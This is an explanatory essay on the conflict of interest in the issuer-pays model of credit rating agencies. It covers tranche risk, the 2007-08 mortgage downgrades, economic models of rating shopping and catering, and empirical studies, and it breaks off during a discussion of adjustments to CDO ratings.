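# Reforming the issuer-pays model of credit rating agencies after 2008

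## How credit ratings are made, paid for and used

A credit rating agency publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrowers are companies, banks, cities and national governments that raise money by selling bonds, and the opinions are for the investors who buy those bonds. S&P Global Ratings (formerly Standard & Poor's), Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. S&P Global alone rated $4.9 trillion of new debt in 2024.

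The seller of a bond, known as the issuer, usually chooses the rating agency and pays its fee. This issuer-pays model creates a conflict of interest because the agency gets its income from the firms whose bonds it rates. The conflict attracted limited attention until 2007 and 2008, when the agencies cut many top-rated mortgage securities to the lowest grades and a financial crisis followed. Legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe then spent years on remedies. Some proposed changing who pays, while others wrote rules of conduct, widened the agencies' legal liability or tried to make the financial system depend less on ratings.

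### What a rating claims

Agencies express their opinions as letter grades. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, describes S&P's scale, which runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to C, with D for a borrower that has missed a payment. Pluses and minuses divide the grades from AA to CCC, and each step on the scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch. Moody's uses different symbols (its Baa3 corresponds to S&P's BBB-), but investors compare ratings across the two scales.

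The boundary between BBB- and BB+ has the largest practical consequences. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade. Lower-rated bonds are speculative, or "junk", and many banks, insurers and funds are either barred from holding them or must set aside more capital against them.

An S&P rating concerns the probability of default, meaning the chance that the lender suffers any loss, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much the lender would lose. If two bonds each have a 2% chance of default, but holders would recover 80 cents on the dollar from the first and nothing from the second, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the share lost) is 0.4% for the first and 2% for the second. The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, stresses that neither measure covers market risk, such as the risk that a sound bond falls in price because interest rates rise.

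A letter grade primarily ranks bonds by credit risk and does not guarantee repayment, so one default among AAA bonds does not show that the grade was wrong. A fair test is to count the defaults in a large group of bonds with the same grade, preferably over both good and bad years.

### From request to publication

An issuer that plans to sell a bond approaches one or more agencies and signs a contract with the one it wants. It gives the agency accounts, forecasts and other documents, some of them confidential. A lead analyst studies the material, questions the managers, applies the agency's published method for that kind of borrower and recommends a rating. A committee of analysts then debates the recommendation and votes. The issuer usually learns the result before publication, so that it can correct factual errors or ask the committee to reconsider in light of new information. The agency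 then publishes the rating, which anyone can read for free.

An agency may also issue an unsolicited rating, which the issuer neither requested nor paid for, or a private letter rating, which only the issuer and selected investors see.

After publication, the agency has to keep the rating current. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) found that some agencies send every outstanding rating back to a committee at set intervals, while others make a lighter periodic check and call a committee only when something looks wrong. Most reviews leave the rating unchanged. Of about 155,770 rating actions that KBRA, a smaller American agency also known as Kroll, took between 2011 and the end of 2025, 88.5% affirmed the existing rating, 9.1% raised it and 2.4% lowered it.

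### Mortgage pools and tranches

The failures of 2007 and 2008 involved structured securities, which work differently from an ordinary company's bond. To make a residential mortgage-backed security, a bank pools hundreds or thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. Until the late 1990s, almost all of these securities came from Ginnie Mae, a government agency, and from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-sponsored companies. All three promised investors that they would cover any missed payments. Private banks could not offer a comparable promise, so they relied largely on tranches and ratings.

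A tranche is one layer of the security, ranked by when it takes losses. The bottom layer takes the first losses from defaults and earns the highest interest. The senior tranche loses nothing until losses have wiped out the layers beneath it.

Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan in default pays back nothing. The senior tranche takes a loss only after 20 loans have defaulted. On average ten will default, so the cushion is twice the expected loss. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the loans are to default together.

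If the defaults are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 0.08%. If the loans all default together or all survive, the chance of a loss is 10%, and the loss wipes out the whole tranche. Each loan is equally risky in both cases, but a tranche that might earn a very high grade under the first assumption would be junk under the second.

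Real mortgages lie between these extremes, but the senior tranche can be at risk even when defaults are far from perfectly correlated. Suppose the same pool has a one in ten chance of a housing slump, in which each loan defaults with a probability of 30%. In normal times the probability is about 7.8%, which keeps the average at 10%. In each case, the loans still default independently. The chance that the senior tranche takes a loss is now 9.8%, nearly as high as with perfect correlation, although the typical loss is about an eighth of the tranche.

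A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process of pooling and tranching. Tranches rated below AAA could be hard to sell, according to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. CDO arrangers created demand by buying these lower tranches from many different pools, combining them into a new pool and dividing that pool into tranches. The top tranches were again rated AAA.

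The calculation depends even more on the assumption of independence at this second stage. In the example, a thin layer that absorbs only the 16th to the 20th default has a 4% chance of a loss if the loans are independent. Suppose a CDO combines 100 such layers from 100 pools, and its senior tranche is safe until 20 of them suffer a loss. If the pools are also independent, the chance that the senior tranche loses anything is below one in a hundred million. If a national slump can hit all the pools at once, nearly every layer suffers a loss when it does, and the senior tranche's chance of a loss is about one in ten.

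The rating of a senior tranche depended heavily on how correlated the model assumed defaults would be. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, the agencies' modelling errors included underestimating the correlation between defaults in different regions and using little or no data from periods of falling house prices. The arranger of a mortgage security also has more influence over its rating than a company issuing an ordinary bond, because the arranger can swap loans and move the boundaries between tranches until the model yields the desired grade, while a company cannot easily change its business.

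### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds that he sold to investors. Poor's followed in 1916, and Standard Statistics and Fitch in the first half of the 1920s. All of them made their money by selling to readers, which is known as the subscriber-pays model. No rule required anyone to buy a manual, and White takes the firms' survival as evidence that investors found the ratings useful.

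In 1936 federal bank regulators forbade banks to buy speculative bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals." Banks now had to consider ratings whatever they thought of them. Other investors had reason to do the same because banks were such large buyers, holding over a third of all outstanding bonds in 1945. State insurance regulators adopted ratings in the following decades.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers for ratings. When S&P announced fees for municipal borrowers in 1968, the *New York Times* asked one of its vice presidents whether this might create a conflict of interest, and he said it would not.

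The agencies' reasons for switching to charging issuers are less certain than many accounts suggest, and White observes that nobody has explored the question thoroughly. The usual explanation, which Brookings adopts, is that photocopiers let subscribers copy rating manuals cheaply, so other investors could read the ratings without paying. News reports of the time do indicate that the agencies were struggling to raise enough money from investors. Another explanation is that issuers had their own reason to pay. Lenders who cannot tell sound borrowers from weak ones will charge both more, so a sound borrower gains from a credible rating and should be willing to buy one. The last explanation is that regulation created demand for ratings, because an issuer without one risked losing banks and insurers as customers for its bonds.

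These accounts are compatible. Photocopying explains why subscription income was weak, while certification and regulation explain why issuers were willing to pay. Regulation alone does not explain the timing well, because the bank rule was more than thirty years old when the agencies changed their model, and the SEC's first important use of ratings came afterwards. Later experience suggests that subscriptions remained a difficult source of income. Kroll and Morningstar each bought a small subscriber-paid agency in 2010, and by 2013 White found both moving toward issuer payment.

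In 1975 the SEC decided to use credit ratings to determine how much capital securities firms had to hold against bonds, with riskier bonds requiring more. To define whose ratings counted, it created a category called the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) and immediately admitted S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Bank, insurance and pension regulators soon used the category in their own rules. But the SEC published no criteria for admission and no procedure for applying. It admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the number to the original three by the end of 2000.

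Issuer payment caused no visible scandal for most of that period. White finds no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to pressure from an issuer, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness. Any explanation of their later failure has to account for this earlier record.

### The 2006 Act and the present market

Criticism of the large rating agencies grew after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, because they had kept its bonds at investment grade until five days before the bankruptcy. Congress responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which required the SEC to set up an open registration process with stated criteria. The Act also let the SEC examine registered agencies and required those agencies to disclose their conflicts of interest, procedures and past ratings performance. But it barred the SEC from regulating the substance or methods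 of ratings, and it left agencies free to choose their business model.

The law brought in new firms but did little to reduce overall concentration. Ten NRSROs were registered at the end of 2024. According to the SEC staff, S&P had 50.0% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, Moody's 31.7% and Fitch 12.5%. Together the three had 94%, down from 98.8% in 2007, and they took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023.

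Government bonds make up more than three quarters of all ratings, so the total mostly reflects the three largest agencies' hold on almost that entire field. Their share was smaller elsewhere, at 86% of corporate ratings, 67% of ratings on asset-backed securities (the SEC's category for structured products) and 59% of ratings on insurers, where the specialist A.M. Best led. In new mortgage securities, smaller agencies have overtaken S&P and Moody's. Of the American deals issued in 2023, Fitch rated 70% by value, DBRS 44%, Kroll 41%, S&P 11% and Moody's 7%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because several agencies often rate the same deal.) *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll led in mortgage securities for 2025 as a whole. Issuers of structured securities therefore have a real choice of agency, which matters for rating shopping, the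 practice of seeking several opinions and buying the most favourable.

### The failure of 2007 and 2008

S&P and Moody's were central to the mortgage business before the crisis. Private issuance of mortgage securities rose from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). By early 2007, structured products reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue. The Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that S&P and Moody's had each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007.

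The mass downgrades began on 10 July 2007, when Moody's lowered its ratings on 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. On the same day S&P put 612 under review, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. The 612 securities had an original value of $7.35 billion, less than 1% of the mortgage securities private issuers sold in 2006, but the prospect of more downgrades alarmed investors. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

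The Senate investigators concluded that the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. For example, the Inquiry Commission followed eight mortgage CDOs managed by Maxim Group. Two defaulted on interest payments, and the agencies downgraded the other six to junk, including every tranche that had started at AAA.

The 2006 Act was already law by then, but it could have had little influence on these ratings. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* dates the first registrations, including those of the three large agencies, to 24 September 2007, more than two months after the downgrades began. Congress tightened the rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

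The two official inquiries held the agencies heavily responsible for the crisis but disagreed about its immediate cause. National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS* reports that the Senate subcommittee considered the July 2007 downgrades the most immediate cause. The subcommittee added that accurate ratings would have slowed the business and so reduced the agencies' own profits. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, but it still called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", a line that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, has quoted in a press release.

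According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies' defenders reply that many respected observers also believed house prices would keep rising. The Service also notes that ratings of ordinary corporate bonds reportedly did not suffer the same failures, although the same agencies issued them and issuers paid for those too. This makes it harder to blame the failures on the conflict of interest alone.

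## How payment by issuers can raise ratings

A useful theory of the conflict of interest has to explain why mortgage ratings failed much worse than corporate ones. Economists have described three ways ratings become inflated. The first is rating shopping, in which the agencies may all give honest opinions but the issuer publishes only the best one. The second is rating catering, in which an agency loosens its judgement to win the fee. Third, some investors have little reason to object to a generous rating, because capital rules or investment mandates favour highly rated bonds and these investors therefore gain from a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

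### Shopping among honest agencies

Suppose three honest agencies rate the same bond. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer picks one of the three ratings at random, the published rating is correct on average. If it picks the highest, the published rating is on average 0.85 notches too high, compared with 0.56 when there are two agencies. (The expected maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1/√π for two draws and 3/(2√π) for three.) A single agency overrates the bond by at least one notch about 16% of the time, but the highest of three ratings is at least one notch too high about 40% of the time.

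No agency in this example has done anything wrong. Investors could subtract 0.85 notches if they knew that the issuer had approached three agencies, but they usually did not know. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and said the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals."

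The bias grows in proportion to the agencies' disagreement. If the standard deviation of their errors is a tenth of a notch, the highest of three ratings is on average only 0.085 notches too high. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) builds on this relationship with a model in which an issuer can look at several ratings and disclose the most favourable before it auctions the asset. Agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by shopping. As assets become more complex, the agencies disagree more, and beyond some level of complexity shopping becomes worthwhile.

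A rough calculation shows why a second rating is worth its fee only when agencies' errors are large enough. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the economic theory, put the typical fee for a $200 million ten-year corporate bond at $80,000 to $100,000. If a rating one notch higher lowers the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, it saves the issuer $200,000 a year. When the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 notches, a second opinion raises the issuer's best rating by about 0.03 notches on average, which is worth about $56,000 over ten years, less than the fee. When the standard deviation is a full notch, the second opinion is worth about $1.1 million.

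Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers' incentive to shop for ratings had little effect until they began selling securities complex enough to be hard to assess. They offer this as the reason issuer payment did so little visible harm for three decades, with upgrades outnumbering downgrades until shortly before the crisis.

This theory also fits the contrast with corporate bonds. Bolton and colleagues point out that S&P and Moody's rate almost every rated corporate issue, so a company can hardly hide an unfavourable opinion from either of them. An arranger of mortgage securities could do so more easily. It could also exploit differences between the agencies' models, for example by taking a pool with many interest-only loans to the agency whose model treated such loans most leniently.

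Even with a single agency, an arranger can achieve much the same effect as ratings shopping by adjusting a security until it earns the desired grade. In one version of their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that the agency has perfect information and reports truthfully. An issuer whose security gets a bad rating restructures it, lowering the senior tranche's risk just enough to earn a good one. Investors who take the grade at face value then pay the price of a typical top-rated security for one that barely qualified.

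### Catering as a calculation

Catering, in which an agency inflates a rating to please the issuer, can occur even when there is only one agency. Suppose an agency's analysts think a security merits an A, but the arranger will pay only for AAA. If the agency gives the AAA, it earns a fee, F. With probability p, the security later fails in a way that exposes the inflated rating, and the agency loses its reputation and the future profit that depends on it, R. An agency that cares only about profit inflates the rating when F is greater than p × R.

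If the fee is $0.5 million and the agency's reputation is worth $20 million, the expected loss equals the fee when the chance of visible failure is 2.5%. The agency refuses at a 4% chance, when the expected loss is $0.8 million, but agrees at 2%, when it is $0.4 million.

A boom can change all three terms:

- **The chance of visible failure falls.** While house prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can sell or refinance, so even badly made securities survive for a time. A fall in p from 4% to 2% is enough to reverse the decision in the example.
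- **Fees rise.** Deals become larger and more numerous. If F doubles to $1 million, the agency will inflate at any p below 5%.
- **The value of reputation may go either way.** Early in a boom, an agency expects years of profitable business and has a lot to lose. Near the end it has less. If R has fallen to $10 million while F has risen to $1 million, the threshold is 10%.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also conclude that ratings are less accurate in booms. They take into account the labour market for analysts, where agencies have to compete harder for skilled staff in good times. The errors come to light in the downturn, after the agency has collected its fees.

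Bolton and colleagues derive the same inequality within a fuller model of the market. An investment is either good or bad, with equal probability, and only bad investments can default. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating, which the issuer may buy or refuse. Nobody buys a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by proposing one. Some investors are sophisticated and understand these incentives, while others are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency had seen a bad signal. If it had, they ignore its later ratings.

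In this model, the agency calls every investment good when its fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from such a rating and refuse to pay the high price, so all the profit comes from trusting investors. The more of them there are, the more the agency can charge and the more likely it is to inflate ratings. Bolton and colleagues expect the share of trusting investors to rise in booms, when investors see less reason to check an investment. More accurate rating models could increase or reduce rating inflation, because they raise the price that trusting investors will pay for a highly rated investment but also the chance that a falsely rated one defaults and exposes the agency.

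In the model, two truthful agencies are worse than one if enough investors trust ratings to make shopping for them profitable. A second agency could give investors another signal, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating, and the issuer can hide the other rating from trusting investors. Two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The model therefore does not justify monopoly in general, but it is a reason to doubt that admitting more agencies would be enough to improve ratings.

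Bolton and colleagues are probably too optimistic about punishment. They assume that investors can identify a lie after a default, an assumption they themselves call somewhat extreme. In practice, an agency can blame bad luck or an unforeseeable slump, so a lie is less likely to be exposed than the debt is to default. The agency may also lose little business if other agencies made the same mistakes, because investors then have no better-regarded rival to turn to.

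Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, study how an agency builds and uses up its reputation. In their model, a monopoly agency is either truthful, always reporting what it knows, or opportunistic, maximising its long-run profit. Investors cannot observe the agency's type, so they infer it from how its past ratings turned out. The stronger their belief that the agency is truthful, the more it can charge for a high rating. A project with a low rating does not go ahead, and the agency earns no fee.

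An opportunistic agency has reason to be honest at first, because honesty raises its future fees. But once its reputation is good enough, and if complex products supply much of its income, it earns more by inflating ratings, because investors now trust it. The agency can repeatedly build up trust and then exploit it. Mathis and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Structured products reportedly supplied more than half of Moody's revenue by early 2007.

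The model also implies that the agencies' good record in the 1980s and 1990s does not prove that issuer payment was harmless. An honest agency and an opportunistic one still building its reputation would both have produced such a record, so it cannot show how either would behave once the temptation to inflate ratings grew.

### The leverage of large arrangers

In the example above, the agency risks one fee of $0.5 million by refusing to inflate the rating. That is realistic when the issuer is a company that sells a bond every few years, but an investment bank that arranges mortgage securities every month can take all its future deals to another agency. If the agency loses the current deal and the next four by refusing, F is $2.5 million and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 12.5%.

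The mortgage securities business was very concentrated. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage securities, by number and by value. In the same sample, 11 arrangers accounted for 92% of the CDOs built from such securities. If the 12 had been equal in size, each would have brought in nearly 7% of an agency's subprime deals. By contrast, a typical company accounts for a tiny fraction of an agency's corporate ratings, and thousands of companies cannot easily coordinate a threat to leave. Large customers could also bargain over price, since the agencies renegotiated their list fees with regular clients.

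Bolton and colleagues' model predicts more rating inflation for issuers that are larger or return more often. This can happen without an explicit threat from an arranger, because the agency's managers know which clients provide the revenue and can see which deals go to a competitor.

### Investors who gain from high ratings

Issuers can gain from inflated ratings even when they deceive nobody. Suppose capital rules make it cheaper for a bank to hold an AAA bond than an A bond, and the saving is worth 0.2% of the bond's value a year. On a $500 million bond, the bank saves $1 million a year. Banks competing for the bond will pass some of the saving to the issuer by accepting a lower interest rate. The issuer therefore gains from the AAA grade and will pay for it, even if every buyer knows the bond deserves an A.

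Investment mandates can also encourage generous ratings. A fund manager who is allowed to buy only AAA bonds, but whose pay depends on returns, will look for the AAA bond with the highest yield, which is often the one with the most generous rating. The manager may understand the risk, but the pension savers whose money is at stake do not.

In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model how giving highly rated securities a regulatory advantage affects an agency's standards. They assume that investors are fully rational and don't take ratings at face value. Issuers know the quality of their own projects, while the agency must spend money to gather information but can commit itself to a rating standard. Without regulation, investors value a high rating only for the information it contains, so an agency that stopped screening issuers would soon have nothing to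 sell. When a high rating also brings a regulatory advantage, it has value to investors apart from that information.

A modest regulatory advantage for highly rated securities may make ratings either more or less informative, but it always increases the volume of those securities. If the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by no longer screening securities and simply helping issuers and investors get around the rules. Opp and colleagues show that ratings can therefore become inflated even when investors are not naive. Because buyers pay a fair price, the harm falls instead on whoever bears the losses of regulated institutions, which end up holding riskier assets than the capital rules intended.

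The legal scholar Frank Partnoy made a broader argument of this kind before the crisis. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), he criticised the belief that agencies live by their reputations. According to the "regulatory licence" view associated with him, ratings are valuable because they reduce the cost of complying with regulation, so the agencies are in effect selling licences. An agency with NRSRO status can keep selling these after investors stop believing its ratings. In the inequality, regulation raises F and lowers R.

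The large agencies stayed powerful after the crisis had ruined their reputations, which Jeon and Lovo see as support for the licence view. But that view also predicts that competing agencies will keep lowering their standards, and Jeon and Lovo point out that S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best when it began rating insurers, a field A.M. Best had monopolised. They conclude that the reputation view and the licence view are both partly true. They also note that rules based on ratings may do some good even if the ratings contain only public information, because the rules can stop institutions from taking excessive risks with insured deposits.

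### When reputation is enough

The agencies responded to concerns about the conflict of interest by arguing that no fee could be worth their reputation, which implies that R is very large. Moody's had a net income of $701 million in 2007. If one exposed lie would cost the agency ten years of such profits, R would be about $7 billion, and a fee of $0.5 million would tempt the agency only if the chance of exposure were below 0.007%. The argument depends on whether investors and issuers would in fact abandon an agency over one bad rating, or over several thousand.

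Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, defend the reputation argument with a formal model. They show that, in equilibrium, reputation can ensure that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay for them. They accept that some distortion remains, because issuers do not have to reveal the ratings they buy. But they think regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more harm than payment by issuers.

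The models disagree largely because their assumptions differ. Jeon and Lovo identify four conditions under which reputation leads to truthful ratings. One is that an agency must not earn much more from a high rating than from a low one. The usual contract violates this condition to some degree. An issuer may pay one fee for a preliminary assessment and another to have the rating published, so the agency loses the second fee if the issuer dislikes the result.

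The agency also needs reasonably reliable private information. According to a VoxEU column, an agency that worries about its reputation wants to appear accurate, but may not care whether its ratings are reliable. If its analysts doubt a security that everyone else considers safe, but are unsure of their own evidence, a high rating is the most likely to look right afterwards. The agency may then suppress the information that investors need, even if issuers pay it nothing.

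Another condition is that the agency must be patient enough to build its reputation slowly. A patient monopolist can report honestly while its record accumulates. An entrant that must prove itself within a few years or close may instead choose ratings that will look accurate in the short run. Investors anticipate this, so they learn little from its ratings.

Finally, the agency must not already have too strong a reputation for strictness among issuers. Issuers who know their bonds are weak will avoid a strict agency, even if investors trust it, so the agency may attract more business by being slightly lenient. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, describe how S&P lost much of its commercial mortgage ratings business after a procedural mistake, then eased its standards relative to its rivals and won some of the business back.

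Ordinary corporate bonds come closer to meeting these conditions than mortgage securities did in 2006. The agencies had better evidence on companies, having rated them through many recessions, and no single company provided much of their income. With mortgage securities, they had little data from periods of falling house prices and depended on a few arrangers. The record fits the view that the risk from issuer payment varies by market better than it fits the claim that issuer payment always corrupts ratings or that reputation always prevents this.

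### Deliberate inflation and unconscious bias

In the catering models of Bolton and colleagues and of Mathis and colleagues, an agency inflates ratings deliberately. It knows that its evidence is unfavourable, weighs the fee against the risk and gives a higher rating than the evidence supports. An analyst's email from April 2007, quoted at the start of Bolton and colleagues' paper, offers some evidence of such awareness. It said that an investment "could be structured by cows" and the agency would still rate it. The email suggests that the analyst thought standards were poor, but it does not establish that anyone knowingly gave a particular security the wrong grade.

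Analysts can also be biased without knowing it. Rating a new kind of mortgage security requires many judgements, such as how far house prices might fall or whether old loans resemble new ones. An analyst who has worked with an arranger for months, and whose colleagues all want the deal to go through, may sincerely settle each doubtful point in the arranger's favour. Managers can also produce favourable ratings without asking anyone to lie, by promoting the analysts who keep clients happy and moving the strict ones to other work.

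None of the four models covers unconscious bias. Skreta and Veldkamp assume unbiased agencies, and Opp and colleagues study an agency that chooses its standard in advance. In the two catering models, the agency always knows what its evidence shows. Yet unconscious bias can make reputation a weaker deterrent, because an analyst who sincerely believes in an AAA rating will also believe that the chance of failure is tiny, and so will see little risk to the agency. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, investors punish only an agency that concealed a bad signal, so an agency that had fooled itself would escape punishment.

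The two are hard to tell apart using statistics on ratings and defaults, because both lead to higher ratings for important clients. Internal emails, committee minutes and records of who overrode a model's result are better evidence of what the analysts believed.

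## Evidence on who paid and how ratings turned out before 2008

The closest thing to an ideal test of issuer payment dates from the 1970s, because Moody's and S&P started charging companies for ratings at different times. Nobody has run the ideal test, in which the same analysts would rate the same bonds twice, once paid by the issuer and once by investors.

### Changes and differences in payer

Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' credit cannot explain why the difference disappeared, because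 it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

The sample covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings lowered yields by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds likely to bring in higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality.

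The test uses only one change at one agency, and an issuer that hires an agency gives it confidential information as well as a fee. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines both agencies' switches to issuer-pay and concludes that this information improved the ratings. More favourable ratings from an issuer-paid agency predicted higher future profits, and its default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of the investor-paid agency. If the information did improve the ratings, S&P's may have risen because its analysts had learned good news.

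Both effects may have contributed. Private information probably matters most for weaker companies, which would fit part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, but it is harder to see why the good news would mainly concern bonds with high fees. However, inflation alone would not make ratings better at predicting default. In either case the effect was small, at a fifth of a category, whereas AAA mortgage securities fell all the way to junk. To explain that fall, payment would have had to distort mortgage ratings far more than it distorted these corporate ones.

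A second way to isolate the effect of who pays is to compare agencies that charge different people at the same time. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's corporate ratings with those of Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers rather than issuers. Moody's ratings changed less often but were slower to identify companies heading for default, even after adjustment for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked credit risk better, as measured by the accuracy ratio, which is one if every company that later defaulted had a worse rating than every company that did not, and zero if the ranking is no better than chance.

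This comparison is limited because the two firms differ in much besides their customers. Rapid Ratings applies a statistical model to company accounts, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees. Moody's ratings also appear in regulations and contracts, so a downgrade that it soon reverses can force investors to sell a bond unnecessarily. In an article by LaPlante (2005), the accounting professor William Beaver argued that officially certified agencies and their uncertified competitors serve different purposes, because the institutions that use certified ratings have different needs. Moody's users may therefore have wanted some of the delay in its ratings. This is a weaker defence of the ranking result, since users don't benefit from having risky companies ranked in the wrong order.

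Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, offers another comparison. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Xia compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, and found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang cite an earlier version of Xia's article and note that the improvement was greatest for opaque firms. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it picked those whose finances were changing quickly, S&P might have watched them more closely anyway.

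Competition from another issuer-paid agency seems to have had the opposite effect. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* measured competition by Fitch's share of ratings in each industry. Where that share grew, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. According to Griffin and colleagues, the article attributes the decline to rating inflation and finds no support for rating shopping. However, Fitch's growth was not random, and the industries where it expanded quickly may have differed in ways that also affected ratings.

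The two results suggest that the effect of a new competitor depends on who pays it. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P by downgrading a company first, but unlike Fitch, it could not offer the company a better grade for a fee.

Investor-paid ratings were biased too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helped investors who wanted the yield without the capital charge. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found no consistent advantage for either payment model. The result depended on which issuer-paid agency was compared. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate.

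### Mortgage securities and important clients

Most of these studies concern corporate bonds, whose ratings held up through the crisis. No large subscriber-paid agency rated mortgage securities, so researchers looked for signs of the conflict of interest among issuer-paid ratings. They asked whether standards fell as the business grew, and whether clients who brought in more business got better ratings.

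In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, a 2010 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied more than 3,000 subprime and similar mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007. They measured the share of each deal that received a high rating, given the risk of its loans. Riskier pools got a smaller share of high ratings, so the ratings were informative. But for loans of a given risk, rating standards fell between early 2005 and mid-2007.

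They also built a simple statistical model from data available when each deal was sold. Among deals with similar ratings, those that looked riskier on this model later performed worse, as did those with many loans to borrowers who had not documented their income. An agency could therefore have improved its ratings by using facts it already had, without foreseeing the housing crash. The study does not show why the agencies failed to do so. Issuers paid every agency in it, and analysts overwhelmed by new kinds of loans could have produced the same decline in standards as analysts trying to please a client.

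Differences in how agencies rated their clients are better evidence of motive. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compares mortgage securities from large and small issuers. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, large issuers received more favourable ratings, and their securities later performed worse. Investors also seem to have partly discounted these ratings, since they demanded higher yields from large issuers. Large issuers may have had worse loans because they grew too fast, but the ratings should have reflected that.

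Efing and Hau came closer to isolating the business relationship in *Structured debt ratings*, published in 2015. Using more than 6,500 ratings by S&P, Moody's and Fitch, they found that agencies treated an issuer better when it gave them more business, even after controlling for the risk of the deal and fixed differences between issuers. The difference was larger for complex deals and during the boom. Because of these controls, the result can't be explained by large banks having unusually good or bad loans. Causation could still run the other way, through shopping rather than catering, because an issuer will send more deals to an agency whose method happens to suit its loans.

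### Adjustments beyond the CDO model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) used a leading rating agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare how much of each CDO was rated AAA with how much the agency's main model would allow. They called the difference an adjustment. In later work with Nickerson, they identified the agency as S&P.

In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that the agency's model allowed an average of 63.4% of a CDO to be rated AAA, but the actual share was 75.5%. This left a cushion beneath the AAA tranche of 24.5% of the CDO, a third less than the 36.6% the model called for. The agency made the largest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of CDOs, the model allowed 42.6%, and an average adjustment of 26.8 percentage points brought the AAA share to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was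 close to zero.

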